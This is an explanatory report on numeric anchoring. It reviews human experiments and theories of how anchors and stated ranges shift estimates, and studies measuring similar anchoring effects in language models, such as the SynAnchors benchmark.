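# Numeric anchoring in language models: how a stated minimum and maximum change an estimate

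## What is numeric anchoring, and what does a stated range add?

Numeric anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number, called the anchor, that the estimator saw beforehand. The anchoring effect is the difference in estimates that comes from showing a different anchor, or none. Psychologists have studied anchoring in people since the 1970s, and more recently researchers have looked for it in large language models.

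Suppose a manager describes a software project to an assistant, asks "How many hours will this take?" and gets the answer 40. This is the baseline estimate, the answer when the question contains no anchor or range. A colleague pastes in the same description and question but adds "Answer between 0 and 500." A minimum and maximum written into a question form a stated range. If the assistant now answers 90, the added line probably moved the estimate, even though the range permits 40. A single pair of answers proves little, however, because models also vary from one run to the next. A range that acts as an anchor is called an interval anchor, which has two numbers instead of one.

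### How a language model produces a number

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the next token comes from that distribution. It writes numbers the same way. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) gives the example of 1.23 as four tokens: 1, the decimal point, 2 and 3.

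The probability of a whole number is therefore a product, which Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, use to work out how likely a model is to give any particular value. For a model that writes one digit per token, the probability of answering 40 is

P(40 | prompt) = P(4 | prompt) × P(0 | prompt, 4) × P(end | prompt, 40)

The last factor is needed because 400 and 4,000 also begin with a 4 and a 0. Every factor is conditioned on the prompt, so adding a line to the prompt can change all of them, though not necessarily by much.

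Text in a prompt can have large effects. Requeima and colleagues gave the model Llama-3-70B the same two data points several times and changed only the description. With a description of daily temperatures in Montreal in January, the model put about half of its probability below zero. For May it put the probability above zero, and for a stock price it put all of it on positive numbers. A user would want these shifts, but the mechanism has no separate way to handle numbers that are there only for formatting. A model that ignores such numbers does so because of what it learned in training.

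A model may also determine the rough size of its answer before writing it. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, trained a small predictor on the internal state of Llama-2-7B after the model had read a series of numbers but before it wrote the next one. The predictor identified the next number's order of magnitude with more than 90% accuracy. Llama-2-7B is an old and small model, and continuing a series is a different task from estimating hours. Still, the result makes it plausible that a stated range affects the size of an answer before the first digit appears, rather than only trimming answers that fall outside it.

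One can measure such a shift without waiting for the final answer to change. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, asked models how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. They put the question alone, after the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 64", or after the same sentence with 79. They then computed the probability of each of nine candidate ages and took the weighted average:

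E[v | prompt] = Σ P(yᵢ | prompt) × vᵢ

where vᵢ is the numeric value of candidate yᵢ. The shift after a high anchor is the anchored average minus the average without an anchor, divided by the latter. This picks up movements too small to change the most probable answer. Owusu and Feldman found that high anchors had more influence than low ones, and in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) anchoring was the only bias tested on which models moved, on average, in the human direction.

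### The wheel experiment and the anchoring index

The classic demonstration of anchoring in people is an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* (Onuki, Honda and Ueda, 2021) describes how participants watched a wheel of numbers stop at either 65 or 10. They then judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 45% among participants who saw 65 and 25% among those who saw 10.

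To compare results like this across questions, researchers use the anchoring index, which goes back to a method that Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set out in 1995. It is the gap between the estimates divided by the gap between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates equal the anchors. In the wheel experiment, the estimates moved a little over a third as far as the anchors did.

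The index doesn't show which anchor moved the estimates. If people who never saw a wheel would have said 25%, the whole effect came from the 65, and if they would have said 45%, it came from the 10. Onuki and colleagues distinguish studies that compare a high-anchor group with a low-anchor group from studies that compare an anchored group with a control group that saw no anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman used such a control group and set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of its baseline estimates. Testing whether a range pushes answers up requires the same kind of baseline.

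For quantities like hours, ratios are often more informative than differences, since going from 2 to 4 hours matters about as much as going from 200 to 400. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, therefore takes the logarithm of every estimate and anchor before computing the index. For the wheel data, this gives ln(45/25) / ln(65/10), or about 0.31. The logarithm works well for Jhang's anchors, which are single numbers equal to the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. It can't be used when an anchor is the minimum of a range that starts at 0, because 0 has no logarithm.

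There is also an index for one person who answers twice. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, asked students for a first estimate (E1), showed them an anchor (A) computed from that estimate, and asked again (E2). The index is

(E2 − E1) / (A − E1)

Someone who first says 50, sees an anchor of 80 and then says 62 has moved 12 of a possible 30, an index of 0.4. (Berthet prints the numerator as E1 − E2, which would give a negative score to everyone who moved towards the anchor, so this report reverses the order.) Berthet also dropped all scores below 0 or above 1, about 13% of the observations. Without negative scores, the average cannot fall below zero, so people whose two answers differed only at random would look slightly anchored.

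It is doubtful whether any score of this type measures a stable trait. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, gave 78 people a set of questions with high or low anchors and found clear anchoring on 14 of the 17 questions they analysed. Yet the four scores they computed for each person had reliabilities at or near zero, with a highest value of 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The question is still open, because their scores used the true value instead of a first estimate, and Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, reports fairly reliable scores from a before-and-after procedure. Part of the difficulty goes away with a language model, because one can ask the question with and without the anchor in separate conversations, many times, and no memory of the first answer carries over to the second.

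### Three jobs a stated range can do

Unlike a number spun on a wheel, a stated range usually has a reason behind it. These reasons vary, and whether a shift in the answer is a mistake depends partly on the reason.

**Restricting the format.** Software that reads a model's answer needs a bare number, which models do not always produce. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) reports that two small models, trained to predict numbers but free to write any text, frequently produced units, words or malformed scientific notation. One remedy is to state a range in the prompt, and another is to enforce the limits while the model writes. *RELISH* (2026) uses two enforcement methods for comparison. One allows only digits and the decimal point at each step. The other takes a probability-weighted average over a fixed grid, such as the integers 0 to 5 for a dataset scored on that scale. Enforcement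 can also change the answer. For example, an average over a grid reaches the top value only if all the probability is on that value. Unlike enforcement, a stated range adds words to the prompt, and these condition every token that follows.

A stated range can be evidence about the value. If the person who wrote "between 0 and 500" knows the project, the 500 shows that someone familiar with the work thinks 500 hours is conceivable, and an estimate that rises in response may be a better one. If the 500 came from a template used for every project in the company, it gives almost no information about this one. Jhang set up the same contrast for single anchors by presenting each number once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as a figure from a "reliable reference source". The anchoring index for the reliable source minus the index for the random number measures how much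 a model distinguishes the two. Jhang notes that a model that knows the exact answer may reasonably ignore both.

**Defining a rating scale.** On a rating scale, the stated range sets the unit of the answer, so a model that gives an essay 7 out of 10 and then 70 out of 100 has not changed its verdict. An estimate in hours already has a unit, so 40 hours is the same amount of work whether the stated maximum is 100 or 500. A higher maximum should therefore lead to higher numbers on a rating scale, but it should raise an estimate in hours only if the maximum is evidence of how long the work takes.

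Percentages are an intermediate case. Jhang's probability questions specify "a number from 0 to 100". Every probability expressed in percent falls in that range, so stating it adds no evidence about any particular one. The range is there to set the answer format, but the numbers 0 and 100 still appear in the prompt.

An instruction such as "Answer between 0 and 500" can also restrict the format and give evidence at once, and the wording doesn't show which its author intended. A prompt with no stated range can still contain numbers that act as anchors. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) had Claude estimate how many hours a professional would need for various tasks. Their prompts contain no minimum or maximum, but one mentions "decimals like 0.5 for shorter tasks" and another lists 0.3, 1.6 and 15 as sample answers, and any of these numbers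 could be an anchor. Tamkin and McCrory found that rewording the prompt left the estimates strongly correlated, at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, but a rewording that doubled every estimate would not lower that correlation.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the baseline estimate is 400 hours and the stated range runs from 0 to 500, with its midpoint at 250. Adding the range can then lead to:

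- a pull to the midpoint, such as an answer of 340
- a pull to one bound, such as an answer of 450
- an answer at the bound itself, 500 or 0
- no change, an answer of 400.

With a baseline of 40 hours, a pull to the midpoint and a pull to the maximum would both raise the answer, so a single result such as 90 cannot show which occurred. Baselines above the midpoint are more useful because a pull to the midpoint would lower the answer, while a pull to the maximum would raise it.

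If the baseline is 700 hours and the stated maximum is 500, any answer that respects the range has to drop to 500 or less. A drop to exactly 500 is compliance with the instruction. If the answer drops to 350, anchoring might explain the extra 150 hours. For people, a stated maximum matters even when it rules nothing out. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) found that people were less likely to move a given distance from an anchor when that distance was close to the maximum allowed.

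An unchanged average can also be misleading. A range that raises low estimates and lowers high ones may leave the mean of a hundred questions the same even though every answer changed.

### An upward shift is not yet an overestimate

An upward shift is a comparison with the baseline estimate. Overestimation is a comparison with the truth. The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

error with the range = error of the baseline + shift

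If the baseline is too low, an upward shift makes the answer better until it overshoots. Teovanović's data on human estimates show how this plays out. In that study 236 students answered 24 general knowledge questions and then answered them again after seeing anchors, which a computer had set at a fixed percentage above or below each student's own first answer. The anchors therefore contained no information about the truth. On every question the mean moved towards the anchor, with quite different consequences for accuracy:

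| Question | True value | Anchor relative to first answer | Mean before | Mean after | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys on a concert grand piano | 88 | +20% | 57.5 | 64.3 | smaller |
| Hottest temperature ever recorded | 58 | +20% | 111.5 | 121.5 | larger |
| Academy Awards for best picture to date | 84 | +40% | 82.9 | 103.9 | larger |
| Civil airports in Germany | 65 | −60% | 90.8 | 68.1 | smaller |

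The means are rough because a few students gave enormous answers (the standard deviation of the first temperature estimates was almost 300), but the direction of the shifts is clear. The piano and temperature questions had the same relative anchor, and the upward shift reduced an underestimate in one and increased an overestimate in the other.

Language models also make errors in both directions before a range is added. Tamkin and McCrory compared estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, with tracked working times for 1,000 software tasks. With no range in the prompt, the model overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and overestimates were more common overall. An estimate of 10 hours for a two-hour task is therefore weak evidence that a stated range distorted the answer, since the model might well have given the same estimate without one. A range that raised every estimate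 by half would make those for the short tasks worse but bring many of those for the long tasks closer to the truth.

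## How do ranges and anchors shift people's estimates?

Nearly all anchoring experiments on people use a single number. *The Interval Anchoring Effect* reports four experiments that compared single numbers with ranges. An ordinary anchoring question is whether someone would buy a computer for more or less than $1,000, and the range version is about a price between $800 and $1,200. Both versions produced highly significant anchoring effects, and the difference between them was not significant.

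This doesn't establish that the two are equally strong, since a real difference can be too small for an experiment to detect. In the computer example, the range is also centred on the single number, $1,000, so a person who reduced the range to its midpoint would react the same way to both. For a lopsided range, such as 0 to 500 hours for a 40-hour project, experiments on response limits and survey options are more informative.

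### Staying away from the limits

In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons report seven studies with 5,279 participants. In six of them, answers had to fall between a minimum and a maximum. In one, 1,165 people predicted the total points in basketball games. They saw an expert's prediction, such as 206, and could move up or down from it by at most 6 points plus the last digit of their phone number. Someone whose number ended in 0 had to answer between 200 and 212, and someone whose number ended in 9 between 191 and 221. The participants knew where the limit came from, so they had no reason to treat it as information about basketball.

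People moved by 6 points or more 44% of the time when the limit was 6 and 57% of the time when it was 15. If the tighter limit had only cut off larger moves, these rates would have been equal, because a person who wanted to move by 10 would have stopped at 6 and still counted. The gap is more striking because the payment rule gave people with the tighter limit a financial reason to move the full 6 points. It rewarded the answer closest to the truth among those the person could give, so an answer at the limit won whenever the real score lay at or beyond it.

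People with the wider limit also saw more extreme numbers, which might themselves have acted as anchors. So in the next study, Lewis and colleagues showed all 1,186 participants the same row of numbers, but put buttons only under the permitted ones. The gap remained, with 19% moving by at least 5 points when the limit was 5 and 39% when it was 14. In the last study, participants could give any estimate they liked, but first said whether the number of hits in a baseball game would be within 1 hit, or within 9 hits, of an expert's prediction. Those asked about 1 hit moved 2.82 hits from the prediction on average, and those asked about 9 moved 4.03.

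Lewis and colleagues propose that people avoid answers that feel extreme, and that the same answer feels more extreme when it lies near the edge of the permitted range. They call this extremeness aversion. The results don't show that a wider range raises estimates, since the measure counted upward and downward moves alike. The expert's prediction was also the exact midpoint of every permitted range, so the results can't distinguish a preference for the middle from a reluctance to move away from the prediction.

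### The range a person already has in mind

People usually have a range of their own before anyone offers them one. Caley (2012), in *Estimating Future Starting Salaries*, tested how an anchor affects that range. Some of the 162 students first said whether their starting salary after graduation would be more or less than £8,000, others did the same with £80,000, and a control group skipped this question. All then gave a lower and an upper figure that they were 90% sure their salary would fall between.

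| Anchor | Mean lower figure | Mean upper figure | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8,000 | £13,528 | £21,566 | £8,038 |
| None | £16,947 | £25,250 | £8,303 |
| £80,000 | £18,394 | £33,094 | £14,700 |

Caley concludes that an anchor pulls the nearer end of the range and leaves the other end where it was. The results for the high anchor support this, since the upper figure rose by about £7,800 and the lower one by only about £1,400, which was not significant. The evidence for the low anchor is weaker. The lower figure fell by about £3,400 and the upper figure by about £3,700, but only the first difference was significant because the upper figures varied much more from student to student. An equally reasonable interpretation is that the low anchor moved the whole range down.

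Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, asked 732 people about hotel prices in Rome. The anchored groups first compared prices with either $134 or $546, then gave a single number for the average price or described a whole distribution of prices. A control group described a distribution without an anchor. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor averages was 2.4 times as large when people gave a single number as when they described a distribution. The distributions also leaned towards the anchor, and both anchors made them narrower than the control group's.

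The narrowing seems to conflict with Caley's result, where a high anchor widened the students' ranges by three quarters. The anchor's distance may explain the difference. Holm and colleagues point out that an anchor could widen a person's distribution if it is far outside the values they consider possible, and narrow it if it is close to the mean. Caley's anchor, a salary of £80,000, was more than three times the control group's average upper figure. A stated maximum is often that far from a sensible answer too.

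### Range offers in negotiation

A seller who asks for "$7,200 to $7,600" when negotiating the price of a car might expect the buyer to consider only $7,200, the end that favors the buyer. Ames and Mason (2015) tested this expectation in five studies in *Tandem Anchoring* and found that both ends often influence the listener.

Columbia Business School's *When It Comes to an Opening Number, Sometimes the Best Bargaining Move* (2015) compares three ranges with a single request for a 15% discount. Asking for "15 to 20%" frequently led to a better settlement, although negotiators used to be told that the other side would hear only the 15. Asking for "13 to 17%" did no worse than the single number and often made the negotiator seem more flexible. Asking for "12 to 15%" led to a worse settlement. So the settlement tended to shift in the direction the range extended from 15%.

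In a mock sale of a used car, sellers who asked for a higher single price got no better deals than those who kept their first number, and were twice as likely to end up with no deal.

Ames and Mason found evidence for two mechanisms. Negotiators can read both ends of a range as signals of the worst terms the other side would accept, and a range can make an extreme counteroffer seem impolite. Only the first mechanism has an obvious counterpart in estimating a quantity, and it depends on the range coming from someone who knows something about that quantity. The studies are therefore better evidence that people pay attention to both ends of a range than that an arbitrary range changes their estimates.

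### Answer options in surveys

In the best-known experiment on response ranges, researchers asked 132 German adults how many hours of television they watched a day. Half chose from six options that ran in half-hour steps from "up to ½ hour" to "more than 2½ hours". The other half chose from six options that ran from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4½ hours". Both sets covered every possible answer, but they can be compared only at 2½ hours. Of the people given the lower range, 16.2% reported watching more than 2½ hours, compared with 37.5% of those given the higher range. Schwarz, Hippler, Deutsch and Strack published the experiment in 1985 in *Response scales*, and Schwarz (1988) gives the full results in *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors*.

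This is the closest human parallel to stating a range for an estimate in hours. However, nobody answered without options, so there is no baseline to show which set of options shifted the reports. Also, five of the six low options lie at or below 2½ hours, but only one of the six high options does. A person who ticked boxes at random would therefore report more than 2½ hours 17% of the time on the low form and 83% of the time on the high form, so a few careless respondents could account for part of the difference between the two forms.

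Answer options can also change what people take the question to mean. In an experiment Schwarz describes, people were asked how often they felt "really irritated". Those given options from "several times daily" to "less than once a week" later gave milder examples of irritation than those given options from "several times a year" to "less than once every three months". The two groups had answered different questions, so the difference between their answers is not simply an error. Similarly, a maximum of 500 hours might suggest that an estimate of working time should include testing and documentation, while a maximum of 20 might suggest that it should not.

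The options affect later judgements too. Respondents given the low television options reported watching less, yet rated television as more important in their lives, presumably because their answer fell near the top of the list. The options also influence people reading someone else's answer. Experienced doctors and advanced medical students were more likely to think that a symptom needed attention if the patient had reported "twice a week" on a form with low frequencies than on one with higher frequencies.

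### Insufficient adjustment

Psychologists still disagree about why anchors shift estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes the later, more exact version as a loop. The person checks whether the current value is plausible, moves a step further from the anchor if it isn't, and answers with the first plausible value they reach. For example, someone estimating the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, where water freezes, and work down. If they find anything from −15°C to −40°C plausible, they will answer −15°C. If they had started below −40°C and worked up, they would have answered −40°C.

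People can report such steps when researchers ask. In a price negotiation experiment that Röseler and colleagues cite, participants recorded every step, and the steps went in one direction and became smaller. The model also implies that people with less time will take fewer steps and stay closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 898 people.

In one of four experiments on time pressure, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing half or twice the true length. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after high anchors than after low ones, and a time limit did not significantly change this gap. In another, 368 people answered classic questions, such as how many members the United Nations has. The time limit cut the average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds but did not change the anchoring effect. Across all four experiments, the correlation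 between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

The model doesn't specify how long a step takes, so a defender could say that adjustment takes only a fraction of a second. Röseler and colleagues think this unlikely. They want to keep adjustment but drop the assumption that it goes in one direction, so that people may overshoot and come back. The basketball results are a separate problem for the model, because a person who stops at the first plausible value has no reason to stop earlier when the permitted range ends nearby.

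One of the four experiments happened to combine an anchor with a visible minimum and maximum, and its result was the reverse of anchoring. Participants estimated the distance between two cities by clicking on a line labelled 0 km at one end and 1,300 km at the other. They received a hint that the distance was more than a low anchor or less than a high one. When the anchor was 100 km higher, estimates were about 56 km lower.

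Röseler and colleagues suggest that a number marked on a line can push nearby judgements away. People may also have combined the hint with the ends of the line, which ran from 0 to 1,300 km. For cities 411 km apart, the anchors were 40% below and above the true distance, or about 247 and 575 km. "More than 247" leaves 247 to 1,300, with a middle near 770, and "less than 575" leaves 0 to 575, with a middle near 290. The average estimates were 609 to 650 km after the low anchor and 415 to 453 km after the high one, depending on the time allowed. This order would be expected if people leaned towards the middle of the remaining range. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation, but the results suggest that anchors can behave differently when the ends of a scale are in view.

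### Selective accessibility

According to the selective accessibility model, the comparison question biases the estimate that follows. When people are asked whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller or shorter than 150 metres, they consider whether it could be that tall and think of features that fit, such as its columns and the statue on top. These features are still fresh in their minds when they estimate the height, which pushes their estimates up.

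The model therefore implies that an anchor shifts an estimate only if it concerns the attribute being estimated. In a test by Strack and Mussweiler, described by Onuki and colleagues, comparing the gate's *height* with 150 or 25 metres changed estimates of its height, but comparing its *width* with the same numbers did not. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, report four experiments in which an anchor in one unit influenced an estimate in another. This fits an explanation based on the anchor's meaning better than one based on the number alone.

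Other results are evidence against the model. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, cites experiments in which the estimated price of a camera moved about as much whether people had first compared the anchor with the price of a GPS device or with the price of the camera. Thoughts about a GPS device should be of little use for pricing a camera. Röseler and colleagues regard the model as falsified, citing later work that includes Bahník's *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*.

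### Scale distortion

According to scale distortion theory, an anchor changes a person's sense of the numbers rather than their beliefs about the object. Someone may feel that 1,000 pounds is about right for a giraffe. After thinking about 15 pounds, 1,000 sounds enormous, so they pick a smaller number even though their impression of the giraffe's weight hasn't changed. The theory easily explains the camera result, because it holds that only the number matters. It also explains why estimating a raccoon's weight influences a person's next estimate of a giraffe's weight.

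If the theory is right, the distortion should fade once the person has used the scale for something else. Bahník tested this with 512 people and 13 objects, including the Eiffel Tower and a football field. For each object, a display like a slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, and participants said whether the object was larger or smaller than that in metres. They estimated the sizes only after finishing all 13 comparisons, in the same order, so twelve other questions in metres came between each anchor and its estimate.

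Raising the anchor from 1 to 1,000 still raised the estimate by about 234 metres, an anchoring index of 0.23. The anchor for the preceding object had no significant effect, and the preceding estimate had at most a small one, although these were the numbers that should have distorted the scale most recently. Bahník suggests ways the distortion theory could still be right. People may have remembered each anchor and recalled it when they made the estimate, or they may treat tower height and field length as different scales. But if distortion works only under such conditions, it can hardly be the main cause of ordinary anchoring.

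### Numerical priming

The simplest explanation is that a number fresh in memory makes people more likely to give similar numbers, without any comparison or beliefs being involved. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) reported five studies in which uninformative numbers influenced estimates even when nobody had asked people to compare them with the answer, provided people paid enough attention to the numbers.

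Wong and Kwong (2000), in *Is 7300 m equal to 7.3 km?*, found that an anchor of 7,300 m led to higher estimates than one of 7.3 km, although the distances are equal. They conclude that people hold an anchor in short-term memory as a bare magnitude with a unit attached, and that the magnitude produces the anchoring effect. Explanations that rely on what the anchor means can't easily account for this result.

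Later evidence gives less support to priming. Onuki and colleagues showed people just the number 150 or 25 and then asked for the average weight of Czechs. The median estimates were 68 kg after the high number and 65 kg after the low one, and in a repeat they were 60 and 65 kg. Neither difference was significant. Phrases without a number, such as "a very heavy person", also had no effect. Onuki and colleagues infer that an anchor needs both a number and a meaning. Each group had about 30 people, however, so they could have missed a small effect. Bahník adds that the studies in favour of numerical priming have tended not to replicate, and that the twelve questions between anchor and estimate should have removed any priming in the slot-machine experiment.

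### Inference about what the questioner knows

A person may also move their estimate towards a number because they think it is there for a reason. Jacowitz and Kahneman, quoted by Holm and colleagues, call this a "conversational hint". In Schwarz's more specific account of survey options, respondents assume that the researcher knows how the behaviour is distributed, that the middle options describe the average person and that the ends of the list describe unusual people.

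Schwarz tested whether people use the answer options as information or merely avoid ticking a box that makes them look odd. The options should have the largest effect when people know least under the first explanation, and when they describe themselves under the second. American students reported how much television they, a close friend or a "typical undergraduate" watched each week, using a low or a high set of options. The share of answers above 10 hours differed between the two sets by 32 percentage points for themselves, 37 for a friend and 58 for the typical undergraduate. In another experiment, the gap was 38 points among students who paid little attention to their own thoughts and behaviour, and not significant among those who paid a lot. How much students cared about other people's opinions made no difference.

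This is good evidence that people treat a range as information and rely on it more when they have little other information. But that can't fully explain the effect, because estimates also shifted when the numbers were visibly arbitrary, as with the phone digits in the basketball studies and the slot machine in Bahník's. Bahník allows that some participants may not have believed that the numbers were random. That explanation is less plausible for the phone digits, which people supplied themselves.

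### Why larger quantities move further

Lee and Morewedge (2022) address the size of an anchor's pull in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, whereas the explanations so far concern its direction. They separate bias, the tendency to lean towards an anchor, from noise, a person's uncertainty about the quantity. Noise grows with the size of the quantity. Someone who glances at 10 dots may be off by 2, and at 100 dots by 20, so a wider range of values seems plausible for a larger quantity. A bias of the same strength then moves the estimate further.

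In 11 experiments with 3,552 people, anchoring effects increased with magnitude, both for counts of dots and for the highest price people would pay for hotels and doughnuts. Comparisons between relevant and irrelevant anchors showed that noise amplified an existing bias but did not produce anchoring by itself.

On this account, an anchor should shift the estimate for a 400-hour project by more hours than the estimate for a 4-hour one, even if its pull is equally strong. If the noise grows exactly in proportion to the quantity, both estimates could still shift by the same percentage. Anchoring would then look stronger for long projects if we compared raw hours, but equally strong for both if we compared logarithms.

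### What each explanation predicts for two bounds

Nobody designed these theories for a minimum and a maximum shown together, so we have to work out what they predict. We can do this with the earlier instruction, "Answer between 0 and 500", for one person whose baseline estimate is 40 hours and another whose baseline is 400.

| Explanation | What happens with 0 and 500 | Baseline 40 | Baseline 400 |
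|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | The person starts from one bound and stops at the first plausible value | Up from 500, down from 0 | Up from 500, down from 0 |
| Selective accessibility | The person considers whether a bound could be right and recalls facts that fit it | Towards the bound they consider | Towards the bound they consider |
| Scale distortion | 0 makes other numbers feel large and 500 makes them feel small | No clear direction | No clear direction |
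| Numerical priming | Both numbers are fresh in memory | Towards the number that is fresher | Towards the number that is fresher |
| Inference | The person takes the middle, 250, as typical | Up | Down |
| Extremeness aversion | Answers near either end feel extreme | Up | Down |

Insufficient adjustment puts a ceiling on the shift. If the person with a baseline of 40 finds 25 to 70 hours plausible, the answer can rise to at most 70, however large the stated maximum. Selective accessibility may predict no shift at all, because a format instruction doesn't require anyone to consider whether the project could take 500 hours.

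Only inference and extremeness aversion predict the direction of the shift without an extra assumption about which bound matters more, and both predict the same direction. Telling people that the range is arbitrary can separate the two, since the shift should then disappear if it came from inference but persist if it came from extremeness aversion. Numerical priming can be tested by stating the maximum as 30,000 minutes instead of 500 hours, while still asking for the answer in hours. The limit is the same, so if the estimate rises, the cause is the size of the written number.

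## Do language models move towards a single number in the prompt, and what happens inside them?

Language models' estimates usually move towards a single number in the prompt, but how far depends heavily on the model and on how the number appears. Researchers have nearly always tested one number at a time, as in studies of people. Unlike psychologists, they can also change the model's internal state before it answers and see how the estimate changes.

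### Two early tests that disagreed

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, 14 of the 15 questions that Jacowitz and Kahneman had asked students. They compared its answer to each question alone with its answer after a sentence such as "The length of the Mississippi river (in miles) is greater than 1000." The number in the sentence was 20% or 50% above or below the true value.

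With the 50% anchors, 12 of 28 answers moved towards the number, 3 moved away, 4 stayed the same and 9 were gibberish. With the 20% anchors, 8 moved towards the number, 3 moved away, 3 stayed the same and 14 were gibberish. The added sentence was also true, so a model that raised its guess from 800 miles to 1,000 was using evidence, and some of the movement may have been reasonable.

In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) used random strings of 40 to 60 symbols so that GPT-3 could not have memorised the answer. They had a later version of the model complete a line of code that gives the string's length. The line above it set an unrelated variable to a small number (10 to 29) or a large one (71 to 90). This number had no effect, as estimates averaged 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones. In another experiment, the anchor was the length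 of a second string, shown as a worked example. Estimates averaged 45.8 after short examples and 42.0 after long ones, the reverse of anchoring.

Shaki and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 doesn't show anchoring and that they could not replicate the earlier result. But they had changed the model, the task and the format all at once. A worked example also gives the model something to compare with, and a string of 50 symbols may seem short next to one of 80, which could push estimates away from the anchor.

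*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) uses 2,430 versions of one simple anchoring test to show how researchers' choices can lead them to different conclusions. The versions combine nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers.

### SynAnchors

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynAnchors, a larger set of 100 questions. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote candidate questions based on human examples. Annotators then kept those with a checkable answer that models were unlikely to have memorised, and looked up the true values. For example, fewer models are likely to have memorised that the Eiffel Tower shrinks by 15 cm in winter than its height. Some questions require a judgement instead, such as a reasonable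 price for a cinema ticket, and have a typical figure as their true value.

Sixty of the questions begin with a comparison. In one, the model must say whether the water used to grow avocados worldwide each year is higher or lower than 3.65 billion cubic metres. It then gets the question again in the same conversation and answers with a number. In other conversations, the anchor is 10.85 billion. The true value is 6.9 billion, and all anchors of this type are between half and twice the true value.

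Each of the other 40 questions comes after an irrelevant number. For example, "The number of socks in your drawer: 939" comes before a question about how many billion trees are in the Amazon rainforest. The true value is 390.

Huang and colleagues generally asked each question 100 times per condition. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the high-anchor and low-anchor answers differed significantly and the anchoring index was above 0.4. The two avocado anchors are 7.2 billion apart, so the median answers had to differ by more than 2.88 billion. For irrelevant numbers, they compared answers with and without the number. A question counted as anchored if the difference was significant and the average relative change was above 0.2:

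relative change = mean of |answer with number − answer without| / answer without

These rules can both overcount and undercount anchoring. They ignore the sign of the shift, so a move away from the anchor counts as anchoring. The relative change also includes random variation, so a model that answered 10 or 20 at random would score 0.375 without any anchoring. The significance test should exclude that model, but not one that combines a small real shift with a lot of randomness. However, the 0.4 threshold is strict enough that the wheel experiment on people, with an index of 0.36, would not have counted as anchoring.

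The share of anchored questions ranged from 22% to 61% across 11 models. These are seven of them:

| Model | Comparison questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
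| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking mode | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The top figure of 60.5% is not very informative, because the percentages for that tiny model imply that only two comparison questions were left after Huang and colleagues dropped those with too few readable answers. The results for larger models are more informative. A number about socks or phone notifications mostly did not affect their answers, but about a third of the questions still showed anchoring when the model had to compare the answer with the anchor first. A stated range falls between these two cases, because the maximum concerns the quantity being estimated but the model doesn't have to compare its estimate with it.

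### Do reasoning models resist anchors?

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 in thinking mode are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They had the lowest totals, and Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning offers some protection. But on the comparison questions, they were anchored on 19 and 20 out of 60, only slightly fewer than the 22 for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The models also differ in many ways besides reasoning.

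Huang and colleagues found that the anchor appeared less often in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on questions where the model showed no anchoring. They suggest that other information in the reasoning dilutes the anchor's effect. This is a correlation, and it could also arise if an anchor with little influence is less likely to appear in the reasoning.

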